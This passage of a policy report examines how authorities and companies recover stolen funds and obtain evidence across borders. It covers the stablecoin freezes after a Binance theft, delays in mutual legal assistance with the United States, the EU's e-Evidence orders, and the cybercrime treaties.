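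Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) lists when each company acted, using TRM Labs' count. The court orders came later (Greig, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, 2026; Radar Digital, *Binance hack*, 2026; US Department of Justice, *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency*, 2026).

| Time after the main theft | Who acted | What they did |
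|---|---|---|
| 37 minutes | Tether, a stablecoin issuer | Froze $971 million, and more later |
| 40 minutes | Circle, a stablecoin issuer | Froze $823 million |
| 1 hour 37 minutes | Ripple, a stablecoin issuer | Froze $40.5 million |
| 1 hour 46 minutes | World Liberty Financial, a stablecoin issuer | Froze $27.8 million |
| 3 hours 44 minutes | The emergency council of Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum | Moved about $30 million out of the attackers' wallet |
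| 14 days | US Department of Justice | Announced court authority to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of the frozen money |
| 20 days | A court in Abu Dhabi | Issued a freezing order for up to $6.5 billion |
| 25 days | US Department of Justice | Announced action for the permanent forfeiture of more than $1.1 billion |

TRM Labs counted $2.7 billion frozen within about four hours, 42 per cent of what the attackers took. Varghese's *Binance wins $6.5 billion asset-freezing order from Abu Dhabi court* reports a total of about $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent, by 19 November. Counts differ slightly because firms value the stolen coins at different prices and times.

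The type of asset matters a great deal, as a comparison with the theft of $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 shows. The same North Korean group took almost only ether from Bybit. Weeks later, companies had frozen about $43 million, or 3 per cent, and investigators eventually lost track of more than $1 billion. Novaknown argues that the response was no better this time, and that Binance simply held more tokens with an issuer.

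That explains most of the difference, but speed also mattered. Ripple acted an hour after Tether, and by then the attackers had sold $48 million of Ripple's stablecoin, more than the company froze. They also swapped about $325 million of Tether's token for ether, accepting a price more than 10 per cent worse than the market's to get out before a freeze. If Tether and Circle had taken three hours, the attackers could have sold much more.

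Officials and companies both take credit for the immediate freezes. A senior Justice Department official said the department's staff had played "the critical role", and Circle said it had acted in coordination with law enforcement. A phone call from the authorities may well have helped, but only the issuers could freeze the funds, and they did so two weeks before the department announced any court order.

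The attackers have been slow to launder what they kept. Three weeks after the theft, wallets linked to it still held $2.35 billion, mostly in ether and bitcoin, according to Elliptic. The attackers had put about $149 million in bitcoin through coinjoins, nearly all of it in the last few days. In that time they also moved ether worth $860 million, mostly to new addresses without converting it. By then the operation had used more than 27,000 wallets and 16 blockchains. Several security firms told The Record that the laundering uses new, automated methods, which would help explain how the attackers manage so many wallets.

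Investigators can therefore still see a large part of the money but can't secure it until the attackers send it to an exchange or swap it for a token that somebody can freeze. TRM Labs' head of policy, Ari Redbord, said recovering the rest depends on finding funds at exchanges in time for the authorities to secure them, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026).

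The court orders turn a company's decision to freeze money into a legal duty and help prepare for the money's return. The Abu Dhabi court ordered 18 firms, including Circle, to keep the stolen tokens frozen, as CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026) reported. The order also covers an updatable list of about 26,000 addresses, so an exchange that receives money from one of them can't easily say it didn't know. In the American case, a judge will decide who has a valid claim to the money.

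How much Binance has recovered is not publicly known. It said the day after the theft that it had begun recovering assets, but by 22 November it had not confirmed an amount. One independent investigator put the figure at $32 million, half a per cent of the theft, but that is the money Arbitrum's council moved, which stays locked until the network's members vote to release it. Binance had replaced all the stolen assets with its own funds by 13 November, so its customers don't have to wait for the recovery. A firm like the one in A has no such funds, and probably couldn't pay for lawsuits in two countries either.

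### Wrongful freezes

Any system that freezes money within minutes will sometimes freeze the wrong money. Officials have heard only one side, and the account holder usually learns of the freeze when a payment fails. That person may be innocent, like a shopkeeper who unknowingly received stolen money from a customer. In India, where police can have accounts blocked soon after a victim phones a fraud hotline, people went to court because banks had blocked their whole accounts over small suspect payments. In 2023 the Kerala High Court told the banks to limit the freeze to the amount the police had named.

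In *Tam Sze Leung v Commissioner of Police*, account holders objected that Hong Kong's police had kept their money frozen for months by withholding consent, without a court order. A judge agreed with them in 2021, but the Court of Final Appeal ruled in 2024 that the practice was lawful. The police could therefore keep using a practice that helps victims abroad, and account holders who think the police are wrong have to go to court themselves.

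The problem is more serious when a stablecoin issuer freezes the money, because no public authority has to be involved. In 2025 a Texas company, Riverstone Consultancy, sued Tether over a freeze of about $44.7 million. It alleged that Tether had acted on a request from Bulgarian police that bypassed the proper international procedures. If a company will freeze money anywhere at the request of any police force, a corrupt or careless force can get the money of people far outside its own country frozen.

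Defenders of quick freezes answer that missing stolen money is worse than freezing money wrongly, because a bank can lift a wrongful freeze, but usually nobody can bring back money that has gone through four accounts and a blockchain bridge. This is a good argument for a freeze lasting a few days. It gets weaker as the freeze goes on, because a small business that can't pay its staff for two months may not survive to get its money back. The sensible compromise is to let officials freeze only the suspect amount for a short fixed period, giving their reasons afterward, and to have a court decide on any extension. The European Union's new time limits come close to this, but stablecoin issuers are under no similar general limit.

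### Privacy and the sharing of financial intelligence

FIUs hold reports on millions of people who haven't been charged with a crime. FinCEN alone received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025. Banks have strong reasons to report too much, because regulators punish them for missing a criminal but rarely for naming an innocent customer. When an FIU shares such a report abroad, the person it names usually never finds out and so can't correct it.

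Governments can also abuse these powers. In 2020 Serbia's FIU asked banks for the account records of dozens of civil society groups and journalists, many of them critical of the government. That request was domestic, but an FIU willing to make it might also ask foreign FIUs about critics in exile. Even well-run systems can break the rules. In 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor found that Europol, the EU's police agency, had no legal basis for running the network through which European FIUs exchanged data, because many of the people whose data it carried were not suspects under Europol's rules. The European Commission later took over the network.

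FIUs reply that their exchanges are narrower than critics fear. Under the Egmont Group's principles, an FIU may use what it receives only for the purpose the sender agreed to, and needs permission to pass it on. An FIU can also refuse a request. In fiscal 2025 FinCEN received 1,131 requests from foreign FIUs and sent 539 of its own, which is few compared with the millions of reports it holds. But these rules depend on the receiving government keeping its word, and the sender has little way to check.

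The objection is weaker for payment recalls than for most other FIU work. A recall concerns one transfer that a named victim has reported, and B's FIU needs little more than the account number, the amount and a summary of the fraud. Governments could let FIUs exchange these details almost automatically, while keeping stricter checks on requests for someone's full financial history.

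## Why does mutual legal assistance take months?

Mutual legal assistance (MLA) usually takes months. A prosecutor who wants evidence for a trial has to satisfy the law of two countries, so part of the time goes into deciding whether the request is lawful. Much of the rest goes into waiting for someone to pick up the file, correcting mistakes and passing papers between offices.

### One request to the United States

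Suppose country D in the invented case is the United States, home to many of the largest AI and internet companies. The prosecutor in A wants the script of the call and the audio file from the offender's account. Both are content data, and US law sets its strictest conditions for this type of data. The table shows the request's path to the United States and back, based mainly on the US Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2022) and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Criminal Division's Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021).

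| Step | What has to be right | What causes delay or sends the request back |
|---|---|---|
| The prosecutor in A drafts the request | The facts, the text of the law, the penalty, the exact account and its link to the crime | Vague facts, or a demand for everything in the account |
| A translator puts it into English | Names, account details and legal terms | A shortage of translators; errors that change the legal meaning |
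| A's central authority sends it | The terms of the treaty and A's own law | Many central authorities forward requests without checking them against US law |
| The Justice Department's Office of International Affairs (OIA) reviews it | The treaty's terms, enough detail to find the evidence, no ground for refusal, enough facts for a US court | Missing facts, which OIA has to ask A to supply |
| An OIA lawyer or a federal prosecutor applies for a search warrant, and an FBI agent swears to the facts | A complete and accurate application | Queues for a supervisor's approval; domestic cases that come first |
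| A judge decides | Probable cause | Too weak a link between the account and the crime |
| The company receives the warrant and hands over the data | A valid warrant for an account it can identify | A wrong account name; data it no longer has |
| The FBI filters the data | Only material that the warrant describes | Large files; foreign languages |
| OIA sends the evidence to A's central authority | The form that A's courts require | Another office for the evidence to pass through |

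Lawyers at OIA, the American central authority, should finish their legal review within two to four weeks of receiving a request. If they have a question, they send it to A's central authority, which forwards it to the prosecutor and later returns the answer. Two rounds of questions can easily add a couple of months, even if each question takes only an hour to answer.

The prosecutor also has to ask for confidentiality if the case needs it, because OIA doesn't assume it. Without it, the company may tell the offender about the investigation.

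### What the judge has to find

Many requests fail because they don't establish probable cause. Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, a judge may issue a search warrant only if there is reasonably trustworthy information that someone committed a crime and that the place to be searched probably contains evidence of it. For content data, the conduct must also be a crime in both countries, as fraud is.

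In the invented case, the prosecutor may know that a cloned voice deceived the clerk and that the company in D sells voice cloning, but those facts don't connect any particular account to the call. A payment to the company from the money mule's bank card, or a hidden mark in the recording that the company recognises as its own, might provide that connection.

The standard is lower for other records. Subscriber and traffic data need a court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to the investigation. Bank records only have to be relevant. An OIA employee told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that many countries can justify an order for traffic data but not a warrant for the content they asked for. A prosecutor in that position may do better to request the login records first and use them to support a later request for content, though this means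 waiting for two requests to be processed.

Other employees said that even some of their most sophisticated foreign partners often need at least one round of questions. In many countries a prosecutor can order a company to produce documents without going to a judge, and officials there often assume that American prosecutors can do the same.

It is debatable whether the US standard should apply. It stops a foreign government from reading somebody's messages just because it says it is investigating a crime. But in the invented case, the victim and the suspect are both outside the United States, a judge in A may already have approved the search under A's law, and the only American connection is the company's location. This is one reason some governments want to send orders straight to companies.

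### How old the usual figures are

The most often quoted figure for the United States is an average of ten months. It comes from a December 2013 report by a group that President Obama appointed to review American surveillance after Edward Snowden's disclosures. The group said only that requests appeared to average about ten months and that some took considerably longer.

The other common figure is 6 to 24 months. It comes from the Council of Europe's *T-CY assessment report* (2014), which examined how countries help each other obtain electronic evidence under the Budapest Convention, an older cybercrime treaty. *Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*, by the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis, summarises its findings on response times. The report drew on replies from 42 countries, most of which had no statistics on how many requests they handled, so the range probably reflects officials' experience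 more than any systematic count.

Both figures also leave out cases in which nobody made a request. The Council of Europe found that police exchanged information with foreign police 10 to 50 times as often as their countries used MLA, although courts often could not use the information. Investigators also frequently abandoned cases.

The American process has changed a lot since 2013, when OIA had about 4,500 foreign requests pending, some of them for years. Latvia's prosecutor general called a press conference to complain about the lack of answers. Starting in 2015, OIA set up one team for electronic evidence and another for all other foreign requests, and the FBI created its own unit for them. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the FBI's part of the work had taken 12 to 18 months on average, but took about four months between December 2016 and May 2020.

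The effect of this on the total time is hard to determine because OIA's database, which dated from 1999, could not reliably show how long the legal review took or when OIA started work on a request it was executing itself. A 2016 bill in Congress would have made the Justice Department publish its average processing time (K&L Gates, 2017), but it never left committee. The department replaced the database in fiscal 2025, so it may now be able to measure the delay properly.

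The ten-month average may be out of date, and no newer one has been published. The current figure could be lower because the FBI works faster, or higher because demand has grown. OIA opened nearly 70 per cent more foreign requests in fiscal 2020 than in 2014. The US Department of Justice's *Performance Budget FY 2027 Congressional Submission* says that OIA "cannot keep up with the ever-growing demand" and warns of longer response times. Agencies tend to stress how overworked they are when they ask for money, but the earlier audit found much the same problem.

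### The European Investigation Order

The European Union has tried to solve the problem with deadlines. In most member states, the European Investigation Order (EIO) has replaced MLA for obtaining evidence from another member state. A judge or prosecutor fills in a standard form and can send it directly to the authority that will carry it out. That authority must do so unless one of a limited set of grounds for refusal applies.

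An authority that receives a European Investigation Order (EIO) has 30 days to decide whether to recognise it and another 90 days to carry it out, or about four months in all. It can extend the first deadline by up to 30 days. If it can't meet the second, it must explain why and discuss a new date with the authority that sent the order. The EU directive that created the EIO sets no penalty for being late.

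Denmark and Ireland do not take part, so prosecutors elsewhere in the EU still need MLA to get evidence from them. Ireland is a large gap for electronic evidence because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there.

### What European prosecutors and judges report

The best recent evidence on both systems is a survey in Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026). Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together, collected 63 responses from judicial authorities, with at least one from each of the 27 member states. The authorities answered between July and October 2025 about their experience in 2024. Each named the three main problems with requests to other EU countries and the three main problems with requests to countries outside the EU.

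| Main problem | Requests within the EU | Requests outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| MLA takes too long | 38% | 73% |
| Authorities miss EIO deadlines | 25% | Does not apply |
| No timely reply in urgent cases | 25% | 38% |
| Replies are often partial | 29% | 37% |
| Too little or no data retention | 27% | 33% |
| Hard to know which data to request | 16% | 30% |
| Hard to draft the request | 11% | 14% |

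These are shares of respondents, not of requests. The 73 per cent represents about 46 people or offices that named length as one of their three main problems with countries outside the EU. The figure doesn't measure how long their requests took or how many were late. Taking part was voluntary, and people with bad experiences may have been more eager to answer. Europol and Eurojust describe the results as indicative.

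This table overstates the EIO's speed relative to MLA. For requests within the EU, the survey split complaints about slowness into two answers, one on MLA and one on EIO deadlines. Between 38 and 63 per cent of respondents named at least one, depending on how many chose both. If respondents used the term "MLA" strictly, their complaints about it within the EU should also mostly concern Denmark and Ireland.

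A quarter of survey respondents called missed EIO deadlines a main problem, though the survey doesn't show what share of orders run late or by how much. Still, prosecutors waiting for an EIO have a deadline they can cite when asking about a delay, which those waiting for OIA usually lack.

Those who send requests and those who receive them also see different problems. Only 14 per cent of the European respondents named drafting as a main problem with countries outside the EU, while OIA's staff frequently complained that requests lacked the necessary facts. Many senders probably see the months of questions as OIA being slow to reply, when OIA is still waiting for facts it needs to begin.

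### Delay that protects somebody, and delay that doesn't

Several of the checks protect the account holder. OIA's review can stop a request that has no proper legal basis. The judge makes sure that the government has a reason to search this particular account. The FBI filters out private messages unrelated to the crime, including those of other people, so that they don't go abroad.

None of these checks has to take many months. OIA aims to finish its legal review within weeks, and American judges can approve warrants within hours in urgent domestic cases. Filtering can take longer, especially for a large account in a language few reviewers read.

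The FBI's improvement is the best evidence of how much of the delay was waste. Its average time fell by at least eight months while the constitutional standard for a search stayed the same. The comparison is rough because the FBI had no systematic process for these requests before 2015, and the later average counts each item in a request separately. But even a much smaller improvement would show that the old delay came mainly from poor organisation.

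Much of the remaining waste is time spent in queues. In 2013 OIA judged that a lawyer could manage 120 to 150 cases, but in April 2021, 27 of the 28 lawyers on its two teams for foreign requests had more than 150. On the team for electronic evidence, a supervisor had to approve every search warrant application, and only 4 of the 16 lawyers could apply for traffic data orders on their own. A second lawyer's check can catch mistakes, but the weeks an application spends waiting for it don't benefit the account holder.

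Some delays partly protect people and partly waste time. When OIA sends a request back because it doesn't show probable cause, that standard protects the account holder. But if the prosecutor in A already had the missing facts and didn't know to include them, the extra round adds delay without protecting anyone. It may also harm the suspect, who could be in custody while the court waits for records that would clear him.

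Foreign requests are also easy to neglect because the country doing the work gets little direct benefit. OIA's former director said staff generally gave them the lowest priority. In 2015 the federal prosecutors' office in Washington received money for eight extra positions to help with these requests, but assigned nobody to work on them full time. OIA stopped sending the office requests for electronic evidence at the end of 2019.

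The United States can work faster when it gives a case priority. After gunmen killed two French prison officers while freeing the drug trafficker Mohamed Amra in May 2024, OIA executed dozens of French requests covering more than 175 accounts. Police caught Amra in Romania nine months later, and the US Department of Justice credits OIA with helping to find him, so at least some answers must have come in well under ten months. A case about one firm's stolen money is unlikely to get this treatment, and may wait longer when a case like Amra's comes in. Some countries don't want very small cases at all. The UK government's *MLA Guidelines* have a separate heading for "de minimis" (trivial) requests.

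### Staff and better requests

More staff would help most with the queue. Between February 2016 and May 2018, OIA's workforce grew from about 100 to about 150, and its pending foreign requests fell from nearly 6,300 to about 3,800. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that more staff generally went with fewer pending cases, but warned that it had few data points and that the pattern didn't prove cause. The reorganisation happened in the same years and probably accounts for part of the drop.

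OIA has trouble keeping staff as well as hiring them. It hired 80 people and lost 79 in the two and a half years to September 2020. New lawyers need a lot of training, so a team with high turnover handles fewer cases than its size suggests. The US Department of Justice has asked Congress to increase the whole Criminal Division from 806 to 910 positions for fiscal 2027, according to its *General Legal Activities Criminal Division (CRM)*. The new programmes it wants to staff deal with fraud and the sexual exploitation of children, so it is unclear how many of the extra positions, if any, would go to OIA.

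Better-written requests take less work to process. Most OIA staff who answered the auditors' survey thought more training for foreign officials would make the process much more efficient. OIA ran 238 training sessions or consultations in 65 countries between September 2016 and December 2019, but a local prosecutor may send only one request to the United States in a career. A template with a question for each fact the judge needs would reach more people than a workshop. OIA has also worked with other countries on an online tool that helps prosecutors write requests.

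### Electronic transmission and machine translation

Sending requests electronically removes the time papers spend in the post or with diplomats. OIA already encourages email, even for requests made without a treaty, so any country whose own law allows email can save much of this time now. A shared system could do more if it blocked incomplete forms and showed both sides where the request was. OIA's old database could do neither, and staff had to copy emails into it by hand. Electronic requests still have to wait until staff are free to read them.

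Machine translation can turn a long request into readable English within minutes, but a person who knows both legal systems still has to check it, because confusing a suspect with a witness could mislead the judge. It could save even more time when FBI staff review an account written in a language they don't read. They could use it to find the relevant messages and have a human translator check only those. In most cases, machine translation would probably save weeks, but queues and repeated questions would still add many months.

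### Joint investigation teams

Countries that form a joint investigation team can avoid most MLA requests to each other. Their prosecutors and police sign an agreement to investigate a particular case together for a fixed period. Each country gathers evidence on its own territory under its own law, then shares it directly with the others. In April 2020, for example, France and the Netherlands formed a team to investigate EncroChat, an encrypted phone network that many criminals used.

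These teams work better for investigating a gang with victims in several countries than a single theft, because the countries have to negotiate the agreement and each needs a reason to commit its own investigators. If A and E both have victims of the same fraudsters, a team could save A from sending several requests for the suspect's devices and bank records in E.

It would not get A the audio file unless American investigators were also working on the case. They would still need a warrant, but they could apply for it in their own investigation without waiting for OIA to reach A's request in its queue. The Council of Europe recommended a similar approach for ordinary cases. A country that receives a foreign request or tip can open its own investigation, which should make it easier to share what it finds. But US prosecutors would have little reason to open one for a fraud with no American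 victims.

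## Are direct orders to foreign service providers faster?

Going straight to a foreign company for data is usually much faster than MLA. But it works best for subscriber and traffic data, and most countries where large fraud operations are based are outside the treaties that allow it. Companies may disclose data voluntarily, and since August 2026 EU authorities have been able to send them binding orders. Agreements with the United States let UK and Australian police order data from American companies. A protocol to the Budapest Convention is meant to allow similar orders among a wider group of countries, but only for subscriber data.

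### Voluntary disclosure

In voluntary disclosure, police send a request to the company, usually through an online portal, and the company decides under its own policy whether to answer. American law generally forbids companies from giving content to foreign police this way but allows them to hand over subscriber and traffic data. Of 197 EU police officers who answered a survey by Europol and Eurojust, 57 per cent said they had used this type of request most, against 14 per cent for MLA.

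Europol and Eurojust also added up the figures that eight companies publish about requests from EU authorities. In 2024 the companies received 303,289 requests, about 3.5 times as many as in 2018. The success rate was 76 per cent, the highest so far. Google and Meta received 82 per cent of the requests. The other six companies were Airbnb, LinkedIn, Reddit, Snap, TikTok and Yahoo. None of the eight is mainly an AI company.

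A request can count as a success even if the company hands over only part of what police wanted. The success rate ranged from 83 per cent at Google to 10 per cent at Reddit, and from 92 per cent for requests from Cyprus to 42 per cent for those from Slovakia, which sent only 26.

The companies' figures don't show how long they took to answer, so the best available evidence on speed is indirect. In Europol and Eurojust's survey of judges and prosecutors, 17 per cent named slow replies as a main problem with voluntary requests, while 73 per cent complained about how long MLA takes outside the EU. The lists of possible answers differed, but that can't fully explain such a large gap.

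The judges and prosecutors had more trouble working out how and where to send a request, and 46 per cent named this as a main problem. Companies often refuse because police have addressed the wrong legal entity, cited no valid legal basis or asked for a "full dump" of an account.

A company may also refuse if the user is outside the requesting country, and tell police to use MLA or a European Investigation Order instead. That could easily happen in the invented case, where the police are in A and the account holder lives in E. So the 76 per cent figure overstates how dependable the voluntary route is for crimes committed from abroad, since many of the requests behind it probably concern users in the requesting country.

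Data that a company discloses voluntarily may not be usable in court. Fourteen of the 27 EU member states allow their authorities to collect data this way, four don't, and in nine the law doesn't address it. In at least 12 of the 14, courts can admit the data as evidence. Elsewhere, a prosecutor may have to request the records again through a formal channel, although by then the voluntary disclosure may have led police to a suspect.

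### Forged emergency requests

Most large companies have a faster process for emergencies, usually meaning an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The eight companies received 28,608 emergency requests from EU authorities in 2024, 32 per cent more than in 2023. France sent 19,186 of them, equal to more than half of its total requests, and Germany sent 4,595, equal to about 3 per cent of its total. France is unlikely to have had that many more emergencies than Germany, so the difference probably comes from how each country's police use the procedure.

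Criminals have exploited this process because the company has to decide quickly and without a court order. They take over or buy access to a police officer's email account, then write to the company about an invented threat to somebody's life. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers who did this. In 2023 US prosecutors alleged that a hacker had used a Bangladeshi police officer's account to obtain a user's home address and phone number from an American social media company. The FBI warned in November 2024 that criminals were selling access to government email accounts for this purpose.

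Companies can't refuse all such requests, because some involve a kidnapped child or a suicidal victim of sexual extortion. They can check a request by phoning the police force on a number they already have, but this is harder with a small force abroad whose language nobody at the company speaks. Several companies told Europol and Eurojust that they had difficulty verifying who was asking. The two agencies now give companies a list of genuine police email domains. This stops an impostor with a lookalike address, but not one who has taken over a real account.

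Many EU countries also have a single office that sends requests on behalf of local police. Companies value these offices because they vet police forces the companies don't know and verify doubtful requests. A company is less likely to be fooled by a fake request if it deals with 20 offices it knows rather than thousands of individual officers.

### The EU's binding orders

Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let a judge or prosecutor in one member state send a binding order directly to a company's office or legal representative in another. According to *EU e-Evidence* (Judge-Raza, 2026), the company generally has 10 days to produce the data, or 8 hours in an emergency. A company that refuses may face a fine, and each state must set the maximum at 2 per cent or more of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

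The Regulation covers companies that offer communications services, internet domain names or certain other online services in the EU, wherever they keep the data. The company must have an establishment in the EU, have a significant number of users in at least one member state, or direct its business at one. Having a website that people in the EU can open is not enough. Chatbots are less clearly covered than email or messaging.

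The conditions for an order depend on the data:

| Data wanted | Offences that qualify | Who must approve the order | Whether the authorities where the company receives it are notified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber data, and IP addresses needed only to identify a user | Any criminal offence | A prosecutor or a judge | No |
| Other traffic data, and content data | Those with a maximum sentence of at least three years, plus certain payment fraud, hacking, child abuse and terrorism offences | A judge | Yes, unless the offence took place in the issuing state and the person lives there |

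Fraud carries a maximum sentence of three years or more in most member states, so a case like the engineering firm's would normally qualify for all kinds of data. The eight-hour deadline applies only when there is an imminent threat to a person's life, physical integrity or safety, or to critical infrastructure, so the case would not qualify for it even if the stolen money were disappearing quickly.

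The Regulation excludes financial services, so A's prosecutor still can't use it to get the mule's bank records, and probably can't use it to get the cryptocurrency exchange's records either. That is a big gap for fraud cases. In the police survey, 54 per cent of officers named cryptocurrency exchanges among the services most relevant to their investigations, almost as many as chose messaging apps.

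The biggest change is in Ireland, which takes part in e-Evidence but not in the European Investigation Order. The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026) describes the country as a hub for data relevant to investigations across the EU. The Irish authorities told Europol and Eurojust that they expected a considerable volume of orders, and are setting up a new office to handle them. Denmark remains outside e-Evidence, and a police officer in the survey worried that companies would give Danish requests lower priority once they had binding e-Evidence orders to answer.

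### Content from American companies

E-Evidence doesn't remove the American bar on giving content to foreign governments. If A is an EU country and the company in D is American, A's judge can send an order for the script of the call and the audio file to the company's European representative. But Judge-Raza warns that a valid EU order may not make disclosure lawful under American law.

The company can object that complying would break another country's law. If the authority that issued the order wants to keep it, a court in that authority's country has to decide, and the company doesn't have to produce the data in the meantime. If the court lifts the order, the prosecutor has to go back to MLA. If the court upholds it, the company has to break one country's law or the other's.

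American law is much less of an obstacle to obtaining the subscriber and traffic data. The prosecutor could have the login records in ten days and use them to support an MLA request for the content.

### The first months of e-Evidence

It is too early to tell whether companies are meeting the deadlines. No public figures seem to exist yet on how many orders authorities have sent or how many of them companies answered late.

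The European Commission acknowledged that member states were at different stages of legal and technical preparation, so some orders may have to go through temporary channels. Portugal published the law it needed on 20 August, two days after the start date, and gave companies six months to appoint someone to receive orders, according to The Portugal Brief's *A New Law Lets Judicial Authorities Anywhere in the EU Demand Data* (2026). Some companies there may therefore have nobody to receive orders until February 2027.

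Many police officers weren't ready either. In a late 2025 survey, 40 per cent of officers were not at all familiar with the new rules and only 8 per cent knew them very well. Eurojust has since opened a support centre that helps prosecutors draft orders and settles problems between authorities.

A more serious risk is that the new system will weaken voluntary disclosure. Some companies told Europol and Eurojust that they would keep it alongside the new system, some were undecided, and some planned to stop it. Where a company stops, an officer who can now get a subscriber's name through a portal would first need a prosecutor to approve an order. For simple requests to a cooperative company, the new process, with its legal deadline of ten days, could be slower than voluntary disclosure.

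### Who checks a foreign order

Critics object that e-Evidence removes a safeguard. In *Nu kan utländska myndigheter begära ut din persondata*, the Swedish commentator Alexandersson (2026) points out that foreign authorities can demand some data from Swedish companies even if the conduct under investigation is legal in Sweden, and often without telling the Swedish authorities. He argues that the EU assumes all its members respect the rule of law, despite problems with corruption and politicised justice in some of them.

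The Regulation has safeguards for the most sensitive data. The notified authorities have ten days to refuse an order for content or traffic data, or 96 hours in an emergency. They can do so to protect press freedom, for example, or because the order would manifestly breach a fundamental right. They can also refuse if the conduct isn't a crime in their own country, unless it falls on a list of serious offences that includes fraud and computer crime. In ordinary cases the company must wait for them before it hands over the data.

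These checks are weaker than they look. Under the Regulation, notice goes to the country where the company receives its orders, which will often be Ireland, not the one where the user lives. Irish officials may know little about a journalist in Slovakia whose messages a Hungarian court wants, and they will have many other orders to read. They also won't be told about orders for subscriber data, which is all a government needs to find out who runs an anonymous account that criticises a minister.

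There is still a strong case for direct orders in fraud investigations, because every member state treats fraud as a crime and the victim needs an answer quickly. The EU could have kept most of the speed and better protected anonymous critics by also requiring notification for subscriber data when the offence concerns speech.

### American agreements with the UK and Australia

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, creates an exception to the American ban on disclosing content. It allows the US government to make agreements with countries whose laws protect privacy and civil liberties well enough. Once an agreement is in force, an American company can hand over content in response to an order the agreement covers without breaking American law. The company's duty to comply comes from the foreign country's law.

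The agreement with the UK took effect in October 2022 and the one with Australia in January 2024. A British order must concern a crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years. It must target a specific person or account, and it may not target American citizens or anyone in the United States. Neither OIA nor an American judge has to approve it.

For stored data, British investigators can ask a judge for an overseas production order, which normally gives the company seven days to hand it over. If country A were the UK, its police could have the script and the audio file about a week after serving the order, instead of waiting months for MLA.

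British authorities have used the agreement heavily, but mainly to intercept live communications. The US Department of Justice told Congress that British authorities sent 20,142 requests to American companies between October 2022 and October 2024. Only 37 were overseas production orders. Nearly all the others came under the Investigatory Powers Act, Britain's main surveillance law, and most of those were for live interception. American authorities sent 63 requests to British companies. So far, the agreement has done little to replace MLA requests for stored messages in fraud cases.

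Privacy groups object that this removes the American judge's probable-cause check. Defenders answer that British judges review the orders, which can't target Americans. A company can also object to the British government and then to the American one, which can declare that the agreement doesn't cover a particular order. That protects users only if the company notices a problem, but the company sees the order without most of the evidence behind it.

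The EU would benefit greatly from an agreement like this. It began talks with the United States in 2019, paused them while it finished its own e-Evidence rules, and resumed them in 2023. The two sides still had no agreement to lift the bar when those rules took effect in August 2026. One difficulty is that the United States would have to accept the courts of all the member states or find a way to exclude some, while the EU wants to negotiate as a single bloc.

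### The Budapest Convention and its new protocol

The Budapest Convention of 2001 is the main cybercrime treaty in force. It commits its members to criminalize hacking and computer fraud, help each other with investigations and run a 24-hour contact point. Under article 18, members must give their authorities the power to order subscriber data from any company that offers its services in their territory, even if it is based abroad. Authorities in 18 EU member states told Europol and Eurojust that their law allows such orders to companies abroad. Authorities in nine others said their law had no basis for any direct order or request to these companies, although all nine states have joined the Convention.

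Article 18 doesn't let a country enforce the order on another's territory. The Second Additional Protocol, which opened for signature in 2022, addresses this by having its members consent to each other's orders in advance. It provides for several kinds of cooperation, with different time limits:

| What the authority wants | Who receives the order or request | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber data | The company | 30 days, or longer if the order allows |
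| Subscriber data, through the company's government | The government, which orders the company to comply | 45 days to serve the company, then 20 days to answer |
| Traffic data, through the company's government | The government, which orders the company to comply | 45 days to serve the company, then 45 days to answer |
| Any stored data in an emergency | A contact point that is always open | As fast as possible |

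If a company ignores a direct order for subscriber data, the authority can turn to the company's government. The two steps together take about 95 days if everyone uses the full time allowed. This is slower than e-Evidence but much faster than ten months of MLA. The 45 days for the government to serve the order on the company are only a target that it must make reasonable efforts to meet. As in the EU, an emergency means a risk to somebody's life or safety. Outside emergencies, the Protocol still relies on MLA for content.

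The Protocol needed five ratifications to take effect. It had four on 15 April 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Costa Rica becomes the fourth state to ratify the Second Additional Protocol* (2026). Eurojust's president, Michael Schmid, wrote in the foreword to the July 2026 SIRIUS report that prosecutors were looking forward to its introduction in August. The Protocol takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so an August start would have required a fifth ratification by the end of April. That may have happened, but Schmid doesn't confirm it, and elsewhere the report describes the Protocol as not yet in force.

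The Protocol currently does little for most fraud victims because it binds only the countries that have ratified it. Its value will depend mainly on whether the United States, which signed it in 2022, ratifies it.

### The UN Convention

The UN Convention against Cybercrime would bring in many countries that have stayed out of the Budapest Convention. Article 41 requires each member to have a contact point that is available at any hour. It would give technical and legal advice and help to preserve data, collect evidence and locate suspects. It could also help provide data in an emergency. Investigators in A would always know whom to call in B, but B's contact point would not have to hand over evidence without the usual legal steps. The Convention also doesn't require companies to answer foreign police directly.

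None of this applies until 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and so far there are only three. Propp expects progress to be slow because national ratification usually is. Countries continue to sign, including Indonesia in September (Lai, 2026, *Indonesia signs UN treaty to combat, prevent cybercrime*). Russia's parliament is due to receive the treaty by the end of 2026.

Human rights groups fear that governments will use the Convention against dissidents. Members can request electronic evidence for any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if it has nothing to do with hacking or fraud. A government that punishes criticism of its leader with five years in prison could therefore ask another for a critic's messages.

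Supporters reply that the treaty is narrower than its critics feared. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* reports that Russia, which began the process, wanted the treaty to cover extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities, but got one on hacking and fraud. A country may also refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions.

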